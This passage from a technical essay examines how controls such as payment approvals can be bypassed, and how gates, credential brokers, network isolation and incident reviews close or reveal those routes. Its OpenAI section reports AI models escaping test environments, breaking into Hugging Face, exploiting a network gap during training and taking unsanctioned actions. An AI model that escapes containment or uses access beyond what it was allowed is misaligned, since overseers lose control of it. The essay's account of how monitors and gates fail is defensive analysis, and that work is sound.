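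The 2021 version already required producers to declare "known unknowns", such as a component whose own dependencies they had not fully listed, and FOSSA lists the explicit marking of unknown information among the main points of the new version. A reviewer can then ask the producer about these gaps, but a producer can mark only the gaps it knows about. An SBOM can therefore satisfy the guidance and still omit a component, a problem that TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* identifies in its title.

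Evidence on how often this happens is limited. TechInformed cites a study whose results apply only to selected Java projects and particular tool versions, and which did not assess the new 2026 fields. Online services also change frequently. According to the guidance, sending out a new SBOM after every change may overwhelm both producers and customers, so a customer's copy may describe an earlier version of the software.

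Build provenance is a related record of how a piece of software was produced, including the source code and the build system. SLSA, a widely used specification for such records, defines several levels of assurance. An earlier draft required that at Build Level 3 the record include every parameter through which an outsider could influence the build. The requirement for recording the build's dependencies is weaker. In the GitHub question *Relationship between resolvedDependencies and an SBOM?*, the user ralphbean quotes the rule from version 1.2: "Completeness is best effort, at least through SLSA Build L3."

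The same passage gives the example of a build that downloads and runs a script, which then downloads an archive. The record should list both files, but a build system that logs only its own downloads would miss the archive, and the record would still look complete.

Even a complete SBOM and provenance record would not reveal either fault in the payment workflow. They describe what went into a program, but programs use the supplier file and the worker's bank credential when they run. The firm needs its own list of data, services and credentials, with a note of how it learned of each entry. An entry that an engineer remembered gives no reason to think the list is complete. If the firm has run a step for a year with access only to the listed items, it has some evidence that the list is complete for that step, at least for the branches that ran and the channels that the isolation covered.

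### Approvals that depend on changing facts

An approval is like a build output because someone derives it from certain inputs and others use it later. The freshness rule in Li and colleagues' SpecHarness applies this idea by tying a recorded result to the versions of its declared dependencies. When a result becomes stale, so does any result that depends on it. If the system cannot establish a dependency's current version, it marks the result as unknown. In both cases the old result stays in the history, but the system must check again before the agent can finish its task.

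Li and colleagues tested the rule with 248 mutations, or deliberate changes to dependencies, such as altering a file's contents, moving a file, changing a configuration setting and changing the program that did the checking. The system invalidated all 595 recorded results that the mutations affected. It restored 570 after checking again, and 218 of the 228 affected tasks recovered after repairs. The other ten stayed unfinished, which is safer than completing them with outdated results. When the team switched the rule off, every mutation left outdated results available for use.

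The comparison with the rule switched off is good evidence that the mechanism works for the dependencies it tracks. The score of 595 out of 595 is less informative, because Li and colleagues count a result as affected only if the system invalidated it. The 595 would therefore not include a result with an undeclared dependency on a changed file. They acknowledge that the protocol leaves out such dependencies and untracked information from outside the workspace.

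Each approval should depend on the particular supplier's account number rather than the whole supplier file, so that it lapses only when that number changes. Depending on the whole file would also catch every change of account number, but if clerks edited the file 20 times a day, every waiting approval would lapse 20 times a day, and approvers would soon start to click without reading. This is the same problem as with autoconf.h in Linux, and it has the same solution.

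To find which facts an approval should depend on, the firm can adapt Licker and Rice's build fuzzing. In a test copy of the workflow, it traces everything that the approval screen and the payment service read. It then approves a payment, changes one of those facts before the payment goes out, and repeats this for each fact. If changing the amount cancels the approval, that dependency is working. When the firm changes the account number, the payment goes to the new account, so the firm has found a missing dependency without having to suspect it first. To find the retry worker's dependencies in the same way, it would need to include the worker in the test copy and make the simulated bank time out.

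## Removing alternative routes by design

Every method described so far looks for bypass paths, and any search can miss one. Designers can instead restrict the last step before the effect so that any path that bypasses the control fails, even if nobody knows the path exists.

Suppose the firm builds a payment gate, a small program between the payment service and the bank that sends a payment above €10,000 only if somebody has approved it. Every payment route ends with the bank accepting an instruction. If the bank accepts instructions only from the gate, the gate is the last step before the bank on every route, including routes through components missing from the payment graph. Deleting the approver from that graph and looking for another route to the bank worked only if the analyst had drawn every component.

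The reviewer then has a short list to check. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for AI agents that manage cloud infrastructure, bases its argument on four assumptions. The infrastructure accepts changes only from a component called the broker, the broker rejects any change without a validly signed certificate, nobody has compromised the signing key, and the active policy sets the requirements for a certificate. None of the four depends on a list of the agent's tools. The first matters most because it rules out other routes for making changes, and the firm needs the bank's help to make it true.

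### Credentials, receivers and networks

Programs often hold permanent credentials with broad permissions. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) points out that an agent, or the code around it, can then send requests directly to the target system. In that paper's design, agents hold no standing credentials for making changes, and only the broker can take on powerful roles. *aiAuthZ* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's tools. The agent refers to each secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway substitutes the real secret after authorising the call, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no secret to use.

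Some agents acquire new resources as they work, and each resource may come with its own credential. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that withholds these credentials from the agent too. The agent receives a handle that works only through a broker, and each later effect uses up a single-use permit.

Giving the gate a credential does not remove the copies that other programs hold. The retry worker's credential would still work the next day, so the bank has to cancel it. To detect copies, *Agent Authenticator* (2026) ties an agent's credential to hardware and has the receiving system check a counter that should rise with every request. If it doesn't, the receiver treats this as a sign of cloning and revokes the credential.

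The receiving system can also restrict who may call it. In a case study of its "safe proxies", Google describes production systems configured to accept calls only from a proxy, which checks permissions, logs each request and can wait for a second person's approval. Administrators can connect directly only through an emergency procedure. *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how Google checks that production software has been reviewed and approved before it is deployed on Borg, the system that runs Google's programs. Google acknowledges elsewhere that some workloads, such as early experiments, have to run without this check.

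A stricter receiver verifies the approval itself. In *Agent Authenticator*, the receiver issues a short-lived access token only after checking, among other things, that the request is new, that its signature is valid and, where the action needs one, that a human approval of that exact request is attached. Banks already do something similar for many online payments. The EU rule, quoted in a published answer from the European Banking Authority, requires an authentication code specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code. Such a code would also catch the changed account number in the payment example if it identifies the payee by account and not only by name.

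The gate can keep the account number from changing after approval, without the bank's help, if it stores a copy of what the approver saw. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that stores each proposed action in a standard form, generates the approval screen from that form, and has the approver's phone sign it. The gateway then executes only the stored action. They ran 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attack cases from AgentDojo, a set of tests for attacks on agents. The gateway stopped attempts to substitute a different action, reuse an approval or extend it to cover more. These attempts always succeeded when the approval was not tied to an action.

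With such a gate, the payment service's second reading of the supplier file no longer affects where the money goes. But if the supplier really has changed banks since the approval, the money will go to the old account, so the firm still needs to check that the approved details are current.

Network rules can also remove routes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) starts by blocking all of an agent's network traffic in both directions, then allows only the service that looks up internet names, the gateway and a short list of external hosts. It identifies those hosts by name because their numerical addresses change, so rules based on addresses are not enough. The firm could likewise block all traffic to the bank except from the gate's machine.

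These restrictions are of little use if the workflow continues when the control is unavailable. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the gateway denies an action if it can't reach its evidence store. *Sovereign Execution Broker* blocks a request if it can't check whether the permission has been revoked. Khan tested this behaviour in SoundGate, the external gate he built after finding that actions could run during approval pauses. When the gate had never started, or when he killed it during a session, the program requesting the action received a refusal and the action did not run. After a restart, the gate released new work but refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash.

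### Khan's ranking

SoundGate can hold only the actions that reach it, so Khan ranks the ways of making sure that they do:

| Method | What enforces it | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer convention | Developers, who wrap each tool in code that asks the gate first | Every tool they wrap | Any tool they forget |
| Static checking | A program that reads the source code | Direct calls to tools on its list | Calls chosen while the program runs, and the insides of other people's code |
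| Network isolation | The operating system, by removing every network route except the one to the gate | All network traffic from the confined process | Shared files, local communication between processes, shared memory |
| Kernel-level filtering | The operating system, by checking each attempt to connect or send | Network connections and messages to any address except the gate's | The same local channels |

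The wrapper is 22 lines of Python, but Khan notes that finding every tool in a real codebase that needs it is most of the work. Static checking reduces accidental omissions but doesn't rule them out.

If a developer forgets a wrapper under the convention, the tool works normally and nobody notices that its actions skip the gate. Under either operating-system method, the tool's first attempt to connect elsewhere fails with an error, so the developer learns of the omission. When Khan ran five agent frameworks inside an isolated network, the gate still stopped every violation he had set out to fix, and the operating system refused connections from an unwrapped tool.

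A program can cause a payment through local channels, without using the network. For example, it might write a payment file to a shared folder, from which another program sends files to the bank each night. Khan therefore adds a filter that refuses certain requests to the operating system. A test tool could write a file, contact another local process and create shared memory without the filter, but all three attempts failed once it was added. Because many tools legitimately need to write files, he also tested a rule that allowed writes in one working folder and blocked them elsewhere.

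Khan recommends kernel-level filtering where the system supports it, because it needs no separate network. He would use network isolation where a program can do without other connections, and fall back on convention and static checking only where the operating system can't enforce the restriction. His implementations run on Linux, and he has not evaluated equivalents for other systems.

Like build-step isolation, these methods restrict only the processes someone applies them to, so an unknown retry worker keeps its connection to the bank.

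### Closing the retry worker's route

The measures differ in whether they would stop a worker that nobody knows about, and in what they do about an account number that changes after approval:

| Measure | Unknown retry worker | Changed account number |
|---|---|---|
| The gate gets a bank credential, and the old ones stay valid | Can still pay | Payment goes to the new account |
| The bank cancels every credential except the gate's | Cannot pay | Payment goes to the new account |
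| The firm's network lets only the gate's machine reach the bank | Cannot pay, unless it runs on that machine or outside the network | Payment goes to the new account |
| The gate refuses payments when it can't read the approvals | Can still pay | Payment goes to the new account |
| The gate sends only the payment it stored at approval | Can still pay | Payment goes to the account the approver saw |
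| The bank requires a signed approval of the exact amount and account | Cannot send an unapproved payment | Bank refuses the payment |

Cancelling the other credentials is the simplest way to close the worker's route wherever the worker runs. The bank's refusals may also reveal the worker, but the route is closed even if nobody investigates them. The gate then has to resend unconfirmed payments itself, about 100 a month in this example, without paying any of them twice.

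The firm still needs an inventory, though a much smaller one, because money might also leave through the bank's website, a standing order or a second account, which cancelling the programs' credentials would not affect. The firm can ask the bank for a list of every user, credential and standing instruction that can move its money. The bank's list is more likely to be complete than the firm's own, because the bank has to consult its records to decide whether to act on an instruction. An omission from the firm's workflow description could last for years, because nobody needed the description to send a payment.

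### Observing a workflow and enforcing a control

Firms often connect a new gate in observation mode first, so that it records what it would have decided but lets every action proceed. *ZeroGate* calls this a shadow deployment and describes it as useful for finding missing connections and requests that the gate misreads. A shadow deployment can't show that the gate prevents anything. After a month, the payment gate might have a log of 50,000 correct decisions, none of which stopped a payment, and the retry worker's payments would not appear in the log.

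*ZeroGate* therefore recommends testing the deployment itself, because switching the gate from recording to refusing is not enough. A tester should call the destination directly with the agent's actual credentials, and the call should fail. A failed call from the tester's own account would prove little, since that account may never have had access. The tester should also stop the gate and confirm that the protected action stops, even when other workers try to perform it. The firm should label any route that the gate only observes as observed only, and exclude it from claims about enforcement.

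On its own, the second check could easily miss the retry worker. Stopping the gate also stops new payments, so no new timeouts occur, and if the worker's queue is empty, it has nothing to send. All payments would stop and the check would pass, even though the bypass path is still in place. The firm can improve on this by testing every credential on the bank's list, since only the gate's should work.

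*ZeroGate* acknowledges that its research prototype would not meet the requirement if the credential holder were hostile. A trusted program holds the powerful token, and the storage service checks a receipt that the caller supplies without independently confirming that the gate recorded the decision. A real deployment would need either a credential that only trusted components hold, with no way to send a request around the gate, or a receiver that can verify the gate's decision.

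### Holding effects at the system boundary

A gate that checks an agent's tools can miss a script the agent writes itself. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and placing a monitor at the machine's boundary. Tool calls and scripts the agent writes both cross this boundary as file operations or network requests, so the monitor does not need a list of the agent's tools.

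The monitor can release an effect, refuse it or hold it. It holds a file change by applying it to a copy that only the agent sees. If the reply to a network request would only confirm success, the monitor can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply so that work continues. If the agent needs the actual answer, it has to wait for a decision.

Holding a change helps when it looks harmless at first. In one example from Hempel and colleagues, a web page leads an agent to install a small program that runs automatically whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate projects need such programs, so a monitor that had to decide immediately might allow this one. Kairos holds the change, detects the program trying to send out a private key, blocks that request and discards the program before it reaches the user's files.

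The design guarantees that every effect leaving the virtual machine goes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before release, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees assume that the monitored channels are the only ways out and that the monitor and its host computer work correctly. They also assume that the company supplying the AI model doesn't help an attacker, because traffic to that company passes freely.

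In tests on AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks, about as many as without protection. A separate AI model decided what to do with the held effects. When the researchers instead refused every effect the written policy did not approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks, with no measurable gain in security. AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so the researchers fed the actions to the monitor through an adapter. The results therefore measure how well Kairos chooses which effects to release, and provide little evidence about whether anything could escape the virtual machine.

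If the firm ran its payment agent this way, a script the agent wrote could not pay anyone without the monitor's release. The retry worker runs outside the virtual machine, so Kairos would not affect it.

### Cost, delay and emergency access

The checks take little time. Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to a network request. Khan ran 20 simulated customer-service conversations with his gate approving every change automatically. The gate released all 20 changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

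Waiting for several systems to agree can take longer than waiting for one. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) notes that a network rule may take under a millisecond and a detailed data check several seconds. Tallam's design lets some checks finish after a low-risk action and reverses the action if they fail. Finishing checks afterwards is a poor choice for payments, which the firm may not be able to recover.

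The firm can also prepare approvals in advance. *ZeroGate* compared this with requesting approvals at the last moment, using 4,800 file uploads. For the slowest 5% of uploads, the final check took about 10 or 11 milliseconds with prepared approvals and between 25 and 334 milliseconds without them, depending on load. The average total time rose because prepared approvals spent time waiting. A payment due on Friday has to wait anyway, so the firm would lose little by preparing its approval on Wednesday.

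Refusals are a bigger drawback than the checks themselves. If the gate is down for 0.1% of the month, about 43 minutes, it will delay roughly 50 payments. The firm can probably accept this, since a late payment is easier to correct than a stolen one. Agents that need broad access may be affected more. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends limits that nobody can override by manipulating what the agent reads, but warns that restricting an agent's scope may make it less useful. However, Google estimates that its policy of making production changes only through automation, prior software checks or audited emergency access could have prevented or reduced the severity of about 13% of the outages it evaluated.

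A strict gate can also lock out the people who need to repair it. In a 2024 account of how it protects its production services, Google says that even emergency access to its most critical services needs another person's approval. Staff receive temporary access, usually for less than a day. A person may act without that approval only to recover from a lockout, using keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system logs the complete session.

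The firm could keep a spare bank credential in a safe that two directors must open together. That credential would be a way around the gate, so the firm has to mention it in its non-bypass claim and should compare each use with the bank's records.

### Drift and concentrated trust

Restrictions can be wrong from the start, and later changes can undo them. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates AI coding agents in restricted environments, tests every restriction before each agent starts. Some probes attempt the forbidden operation directly, some try to get around the restriction, and others check that permitted operations still work. The firm could run similar tests every night by trying to reach the bank from an ordinary server, which should fail, and sending a small payment through the gate, which should succeed.

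Other checks examine the settings. *aiAuthZ* includes a program that scans an agent's configuration and reports an error if built-in tools offer the same functions as the gateway. Google supplies secure templates for its proxy policies, which can include test commands, each listed with its expected decision. None of these would detect a credential that the bank issued to another department in June, so the firm also needs to request the bank's list regularly.

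The more the firm relies on its gate, the more damage a fault or a takeover can do. Google answers this concern about its own proxies by saying that they act with the permissions of the person making the request and have no special privileges. That isn't true of the payment gate while it holds the only bank credential, because anyone who took it over could send any payment. If the bank checked the approver's signature itself, an intruder in the gate could stop payments but could not forge an approval. This may take custom work, because Kodathala and colleagues examined the interfaces of existing agent systems and found none that produced an approval record an outside party could verify.

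Running several copies of the gate protects against breakdowns but makes single-use approvals harder to enforce. *ZeroGate* warns that two copies with separate databases could each accept the same approval, and the firm would pay twice. Khan built a version in which three copies share a record of each decision before acting on it. When he killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and blocked a repeat of an earlier action. With a simulated network delay of 10 milliseconds per round trip, each decision took about 21 milliseconds, still short for a payment.

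Concentration also has an advantage, because people can analyse a single small component completely, as Anderson requires. Khan used proofs and exhaustive checks on the part of SoundGate that decides whether to release an action. Random testing and model checking found two defects that ordinary tests had missed, and he fixed both. One allowed a program to release a held action by resubmitting it as an action that needed no approval. The proofs apply to a model of the decision logic, and the evidence that the running code matches this model comes from extensive testing. The proofs also don't cover the operating system, the software that links the three copies, or the secret that authenticates the approver's decisions. Anyone who steals that secret can approve a payment and make the gate release it.

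## What incident investigations have found

Incident reports can reveal faults that tests and proofs miss because nobody had imagined them, often in systems whose owners had taken considerable care. Four such incidents are well documented: a Facebook outage in 2021, a backdoor in the xz compression library in 2024, an AWS outage in 2025 and an OpenAI training run that reached the internet in 2026. The xz and OpenAI incidents each involved a route around a control. At Facebook, the control checked a harmful command but failed to stop it. At AWS, the result of a check was out of date by the time the system acted on it. Undeclared dependencies then made both outages worse.

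### The Facebook outage of October 2021

A private network called the backbone connects Facebook's data centres, and engineers often take part of it offline for maintenance. Facebook (2021) reported that on 4 October 2021, a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected all of it. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such mistakes, but a bug prevented the tool from blocking the command.

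A second safeguard then took Facebook off the internet. The company's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, withdraw from the internet if they can't reach the data centres, because this usually means their own connection is faulty. The rule makes sense when one location has a problem, but the backbone failure made every location withdraw at once, so nobody outside could find Facebook even though the DNS servers still worked.

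Facebook's recovery tools had an undeclared dependency on the systems they were supposed to repair. Many internal tools for investigating outages needed DNS. Remote access to the data centres and the separate "out-of-band" network meant for emergencies were both down, so Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict physical security delayed them. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) puts the length of the outage at about six hours.

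Facebook's report gives no date for when the bug entered the audit tool or when the recovery tools came to depend on the network. The outage revealed both the bug and the dependency. Facebook already ran drills in which it switched off a service, a data centre or a whole region, and these helped engineers restore traffic without overloading the electrical systems. It had never simulated the loss of the backbone, but said after the outage that it would look for ways to do so. It kept its physical security because it judged the protection worth a slower recovery from a rare event. The firm in the payment example keeps an emergency bank credential in a safe, and should at least check that the safe can be opened without the company network.

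### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for these records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently so that one can carry on if another fails.

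Before an Enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. This normally suffices, because applying a plan takes little time. On 19 October it failed as follows:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, then met unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, which did not repeat its check, wrote its old plan over the newer one.
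4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, since it was many generations out of date.
5. The deletion emptied DynamoDB's main DNS record in the Northern Virginia region and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

The Enactor's check was correct when made but out of date by the time the Enactor used the result. The same problem occurs when a supplier's account number changes after approval. The redundancy also contributed, because the fault could occur only when two Enactors were working at once.

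AWS calls the defect "latent" but does not say how long it had existed. Once it took effect, programs that tried to connect to DynamoDB failed immediately. Engineers identified the DNS records as the source within 50 minutes and restored them by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted almost 12 more hours.

Much of the delay came from EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 keeps a lease on each physical machine it manages, and the system that renews the leases needs DynamoDB. Servers that were already running stayed up, but leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, there were so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers didn't finish restoring the leases until 5:28 a.m. The backlog then delayed network settings for new servers, which caused health checks to take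 working equipment out of service.

Two smaller failures show how hard such dependencies are to spot. Redshift, a data-analysis service, had a defect that made it look up certain users' groups in Northern Virginia wherever the customer was, so for about an hour and a half customers in every AWS region could not run queries with a common type of credential. The AWS Support Center moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass the account-information system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, and the Support Center locked out legitimate users. The payment firm could make the same mistake if it tests its gate with approval records that are unavailable but not with records that are wrong.

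AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the defect and add protection against incorrect plans. It also announced a limit on how much equipment a failed health check can remove, and new tests of the recovery procedure for EC2's leases.

### The xz backdoor of 2024

Most administrators log in to remote Linux machines through OpenSSH, so its login check protects almost everything else on them. OpenSSH does not directly use xz, a compression library. However, Debian and several other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, which starts and supervises other programs. The systemd library uses xz, so on those distributions OpenSSH also loaded xz's code. A reviewer who read only OpenSSH's own source code would have had no reason to examine xz.

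Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described this chain on 29 March 2024. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz contained hidden code that interfered with how OpenSSH verified login keys, and Freund thought the code probably gave an intruder some form of access. The code came from an account with permission to change xz. Freund thought the account's owner was more likely to have been involved than to have had their computer taken over.

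The project's source repository was incomplete too. Part of the hidden code was only in the released packages, so looking at the repository would not reveal anything wrong, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) pointed out.

Version 5.6.0 had appeared in late February, so the backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks. Freund, who is not a security researcher, noticed it because a refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and a tool for checking memory use reported errors. At first Freund suspected only Debian's copy. Few distributions had adopted the affected versions by then, and most of those were pre-release. If the hidden code had run faster, it might well have reached far more machines before anyone noticed it.

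A day later, Patrakov (2024) noted on the same mailing list that GitHub had disabled the xz repository. Linux Compatible listed updates or notices from Debian, Fedora, Arch, Gentoo and Kali. Withdrawing the two bad versions did not by itself remove the login program's indirect dependency on the compression library.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by isolating its research systems more strictly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and paused some training for two weeks.

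By September, OpenAI was training models to search a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It had written a safety case, a structured argument that the arrangement was safe enough. OpenAI assumed in the safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

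On 20 September, a research model exploited a gap in the network restrictions during a search task. It contacted a public chatbot and, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, sent it a test question and 18 requests for help. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

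The automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI had expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. The 15 minutes are also counted only from the breach, although the gap existed before the model used it.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It blocked the route in two independent layers and decided not to resume training the model involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the containment the company now uses. Sandboxes limit each model's privileges, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computers, and outer barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test this containment by trying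 to reach the internet, escape, or communicate with agents they should be isolated from.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that the agents in these tests found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding it from the monitors. They did find previously unknown software vulnerabilities, ways out of virtual machines and hardware effects, similar to Spectre and Meltdown, through which agents could communicate.

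The research systems also still need some outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that, after July, OpenAI kept a few for metrics, logging and authentication, and that its testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. People tend to think of logging and authentication as part of the protection, so they can easily leave these services off an inventory of ways out of the system.

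OpenAI also built a central stop called Control Room. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job needs Control Room's permission to get output from a model. A job's output ends within 35 seconds after someone orders it to stop, and if Control Room itself fails, no job gets any output. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because there are few routes through it, whereas research jobs vary and change often. A payment gate is placed at the bank for the same reason. The check could still miss a model running outside that software, and OpenAI constantly looks for such models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

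A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute shows how a permitted connection can fall outside a control. The institute authorised agents to attack only a simulated network, but also gave them live internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents which uses of this access were allowed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network.

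### Which methods would have found the faults

The answers below are judgements, and they benefit from knowing what went wrong.

| Fault | Tests | Path analysis | Tracing | Design restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's audit tool let a harmful command through | Probably, if testers gave it harmful commands | No, the command did reach the tool | No | Could limit how much one command disconnects |
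| Facebook's recovery tools needed the failed network | Yes, in a drill without the backbone | Probably | Probably | Yes, if emergency access is truly separate |
| AWS's check went out of date | Only with deliberate delays | Yes, with two Enactors in the model | Unlikely | Yes, by repeating the check at the moment of writing |
| Redshift depended on one region | Yes, with that region cut off | Probably | Yes | Yes, by blocking calls to other regions |
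| The login program loaded xz | Unlikely | Yes, if it covered the distributions' changes | Yes | Yes, by removing the link |
| xz contained a backdoor | Only by luck | Unlikely, from the repository alone | Unlikely | Could keep xz out of the login program |
| OpenAI's network restrictions had a gap | Probably | Probably, if it covered every network service | Only once something used the gap | Yes, with a second independent block |

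The AWS defect is the strongest argument for analysis. It required a slow Enactor, a newer plan and a clean-up at almost the same moment, so ordinary tests could have run for years without producing it. A model with two Enactors and a handful of plans has few possible orders of events, and a program can check them all. To find the defect, the model would have to allow a long delay between the check and the write, which an analyst who assumed that plans apply quickly might leave out.

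Tracing works best for dependencies in daily use. A single trace of the right kind of Redshift query in Europe would have shown a call to Northern Virginia. Listing the libraries that the login program loads would have revealed xz, but not that anything was wrong with it. Almost all the undeclared dependencies that Bezemer and colleagues traced were harmless, and a reviewer who saw xz in a similar list in 2023 would probably not have investigated it.

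Design restrictions would have helped with every fault in the table, although in two cases they would only have limited the damage. But Facebook and OpenAI already had such restrictions. Facebook's out-of-band network was supposed to survive the loss of the main one, and OpenAI's network rules were supposed to keep models off the internet. A restriction therefore needs to be tested under the conditions it is designed for, which for Facebook would have meant switching off the backbone.

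Tests before release can also miss behaviour that appears only in long use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations.

None of the four methods found any of these faults before they caused trouble. The faults at Facebook and AWS were discovered because of the outages, and the backdoor because of a half-second delay. Only OpenAI's breach was found by a mechanism built to detect it.

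### What case reports leave out

A failure can be investigated only after someone discovers it, so any collection of cases will underrepresent faults that are hard to notice. Suppose that in some industry 10 hidden faults cause outages and 100 others quietly let actions past a control. If people notice every outage but only one in 20 of the quiet faults, the published record will contain 10 outages and 5 bypasses. Outages will then make up two thirds of the known cases but only about 9% of the faults. The payment firm's retry worker would be one of the quiet faults.

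The four incidents also can't show how common each kind of fault is, because nobody has published how many similar defects lie dormant at other companies or how often comparable systems run without trouble. The 13 public reports that Khan collected have the same limitation. For AI systems, even the number of incidents is uncertain. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports OpenAI's view that there is no clear industry standard for reporting unexpected AI behaviour, especially when it falls short of a conventional security breach.

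The organisation that failed usually also controls the evidence. APNIC's *Learning from Facebook's mistakes* (2021) called Facebook's first statement uninformative and relied instead on an account by Cloudflare, an internet company that had watched the outage from outside. Facebook's second report was much better, but Communications of the ACM found that the exact command, audit tool and bug remained uncertain, and the company declined to add anything. The table's claim that tests would have caught the bug is therefore qualified with "probably". Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* notes that outside evaluators had not verified all of OpenAI's fixes.

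Before the outage, rehearsing the loss of its backbone was one of a great many drills Facebook could have run. A company that has to choose a few drills for the year will leave out most of the others, so the need for this one looks obvious only in hindsight.

Replaying an old incident through a new safeguard has a similar weakness. OpenAI replayed the July break-in through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after learning about the break-in, so the replay mainly shows that the monitoring would catch a repeat. The September incident was a fairer test because nobody had planned it. The monitoring detected it within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed.

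## Matching effects to approvals in operating records

Published incidents include only failures that somebody noticed. A firm can search its own records for others, but the approval log is the wrong place to start because a payment that bypasses approval leaves no entry there. A reviewer could find every approval from March in order even if unapproved payments left the account throughout the month.

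The remedy is to start from the effects, taking each payment on the bank statement and looking for its approval. The bank records every payment from the account, whichever program sent the instruction, and nobody at the firm can edit the bank's copy.

Auditors seldom match every payment to its approval. Jans and Eulerich (2022), in *Process Mining for Financial Auditing*, explain that an external auditor with unlimited resources could trace each recorded transaction back to its origin. In practice, auditors examine the controls, for example by testing whether the system will pay an invoice without an approved order. They then assume that good controls produce accurate data, which may not hold for a payment that bypasses the controls.

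### A month of payments

Suppose the March bank statement shows 1,000 payments above €10,000, and the approval log has 1,000 approvals for the same month. The totals agree, but the firm gets a different picture when it looks for an earlier approval of the same amount to the same supplier and account:

| Result | Payments |
|---|---|
| Matching approval given in March | 970 |
| Matching approval given in February | 14 |
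| Only matching approval already used for another payment | 1 |
| Approval matches the supplier and amount, but not the account | 5 |
| No approval found | 10 |
| All payments above €10,000 | 1,000 |

The totals agreed by coincidence. Of the 1,000 March approvals, 970 match a payment, five are for payments that went to a different account, and 25 are for payments that will go out in April. Those 25 offset the 14 payments approved in February and the 11 with no approval of their own.

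The February approvals show why the firm can't compare each month in isolation. But if it looks back too far, it could match an old, unused approval to a new payment that nobody approved. The firm should also ignore any approval dated after the payment, since somebody may have added it to tidy the records.

The duplicate shows up only if the firm matches each approval to no more than one payment. The bank had made the first payment, but its confirmation timed out, so the retry worker sent the money again. An investigator who looks into the duplicate will probably find the worker.

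The five account mismatches are the stale approvals described earlier, unless somebody typed the wrong number into the approval record. The firm can detect these mismatches only if that record includes the account number the approver saw.

Split payments are missing from the table because each part is below the limit. To find them, the firm has to group the month's other 49,000 payments by invoice. Suppose it finds four invoices above €10,000 that somebody paid in two smaller parts without approval. Counting each split invoice as one payment, the firm now has 20 to investigate.

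The retry worker would still be easy to miss in a month without a duplicate. It resends about 100 payments a month, of which perhaps two exceed €10,000, and both will normally have an approval. To find the route, the firm should ask the bank which credential was used to send each instruction. About 100 payments would then appear under a credential missing from the workflow's description.

### Comparing recorded events with the permitted process

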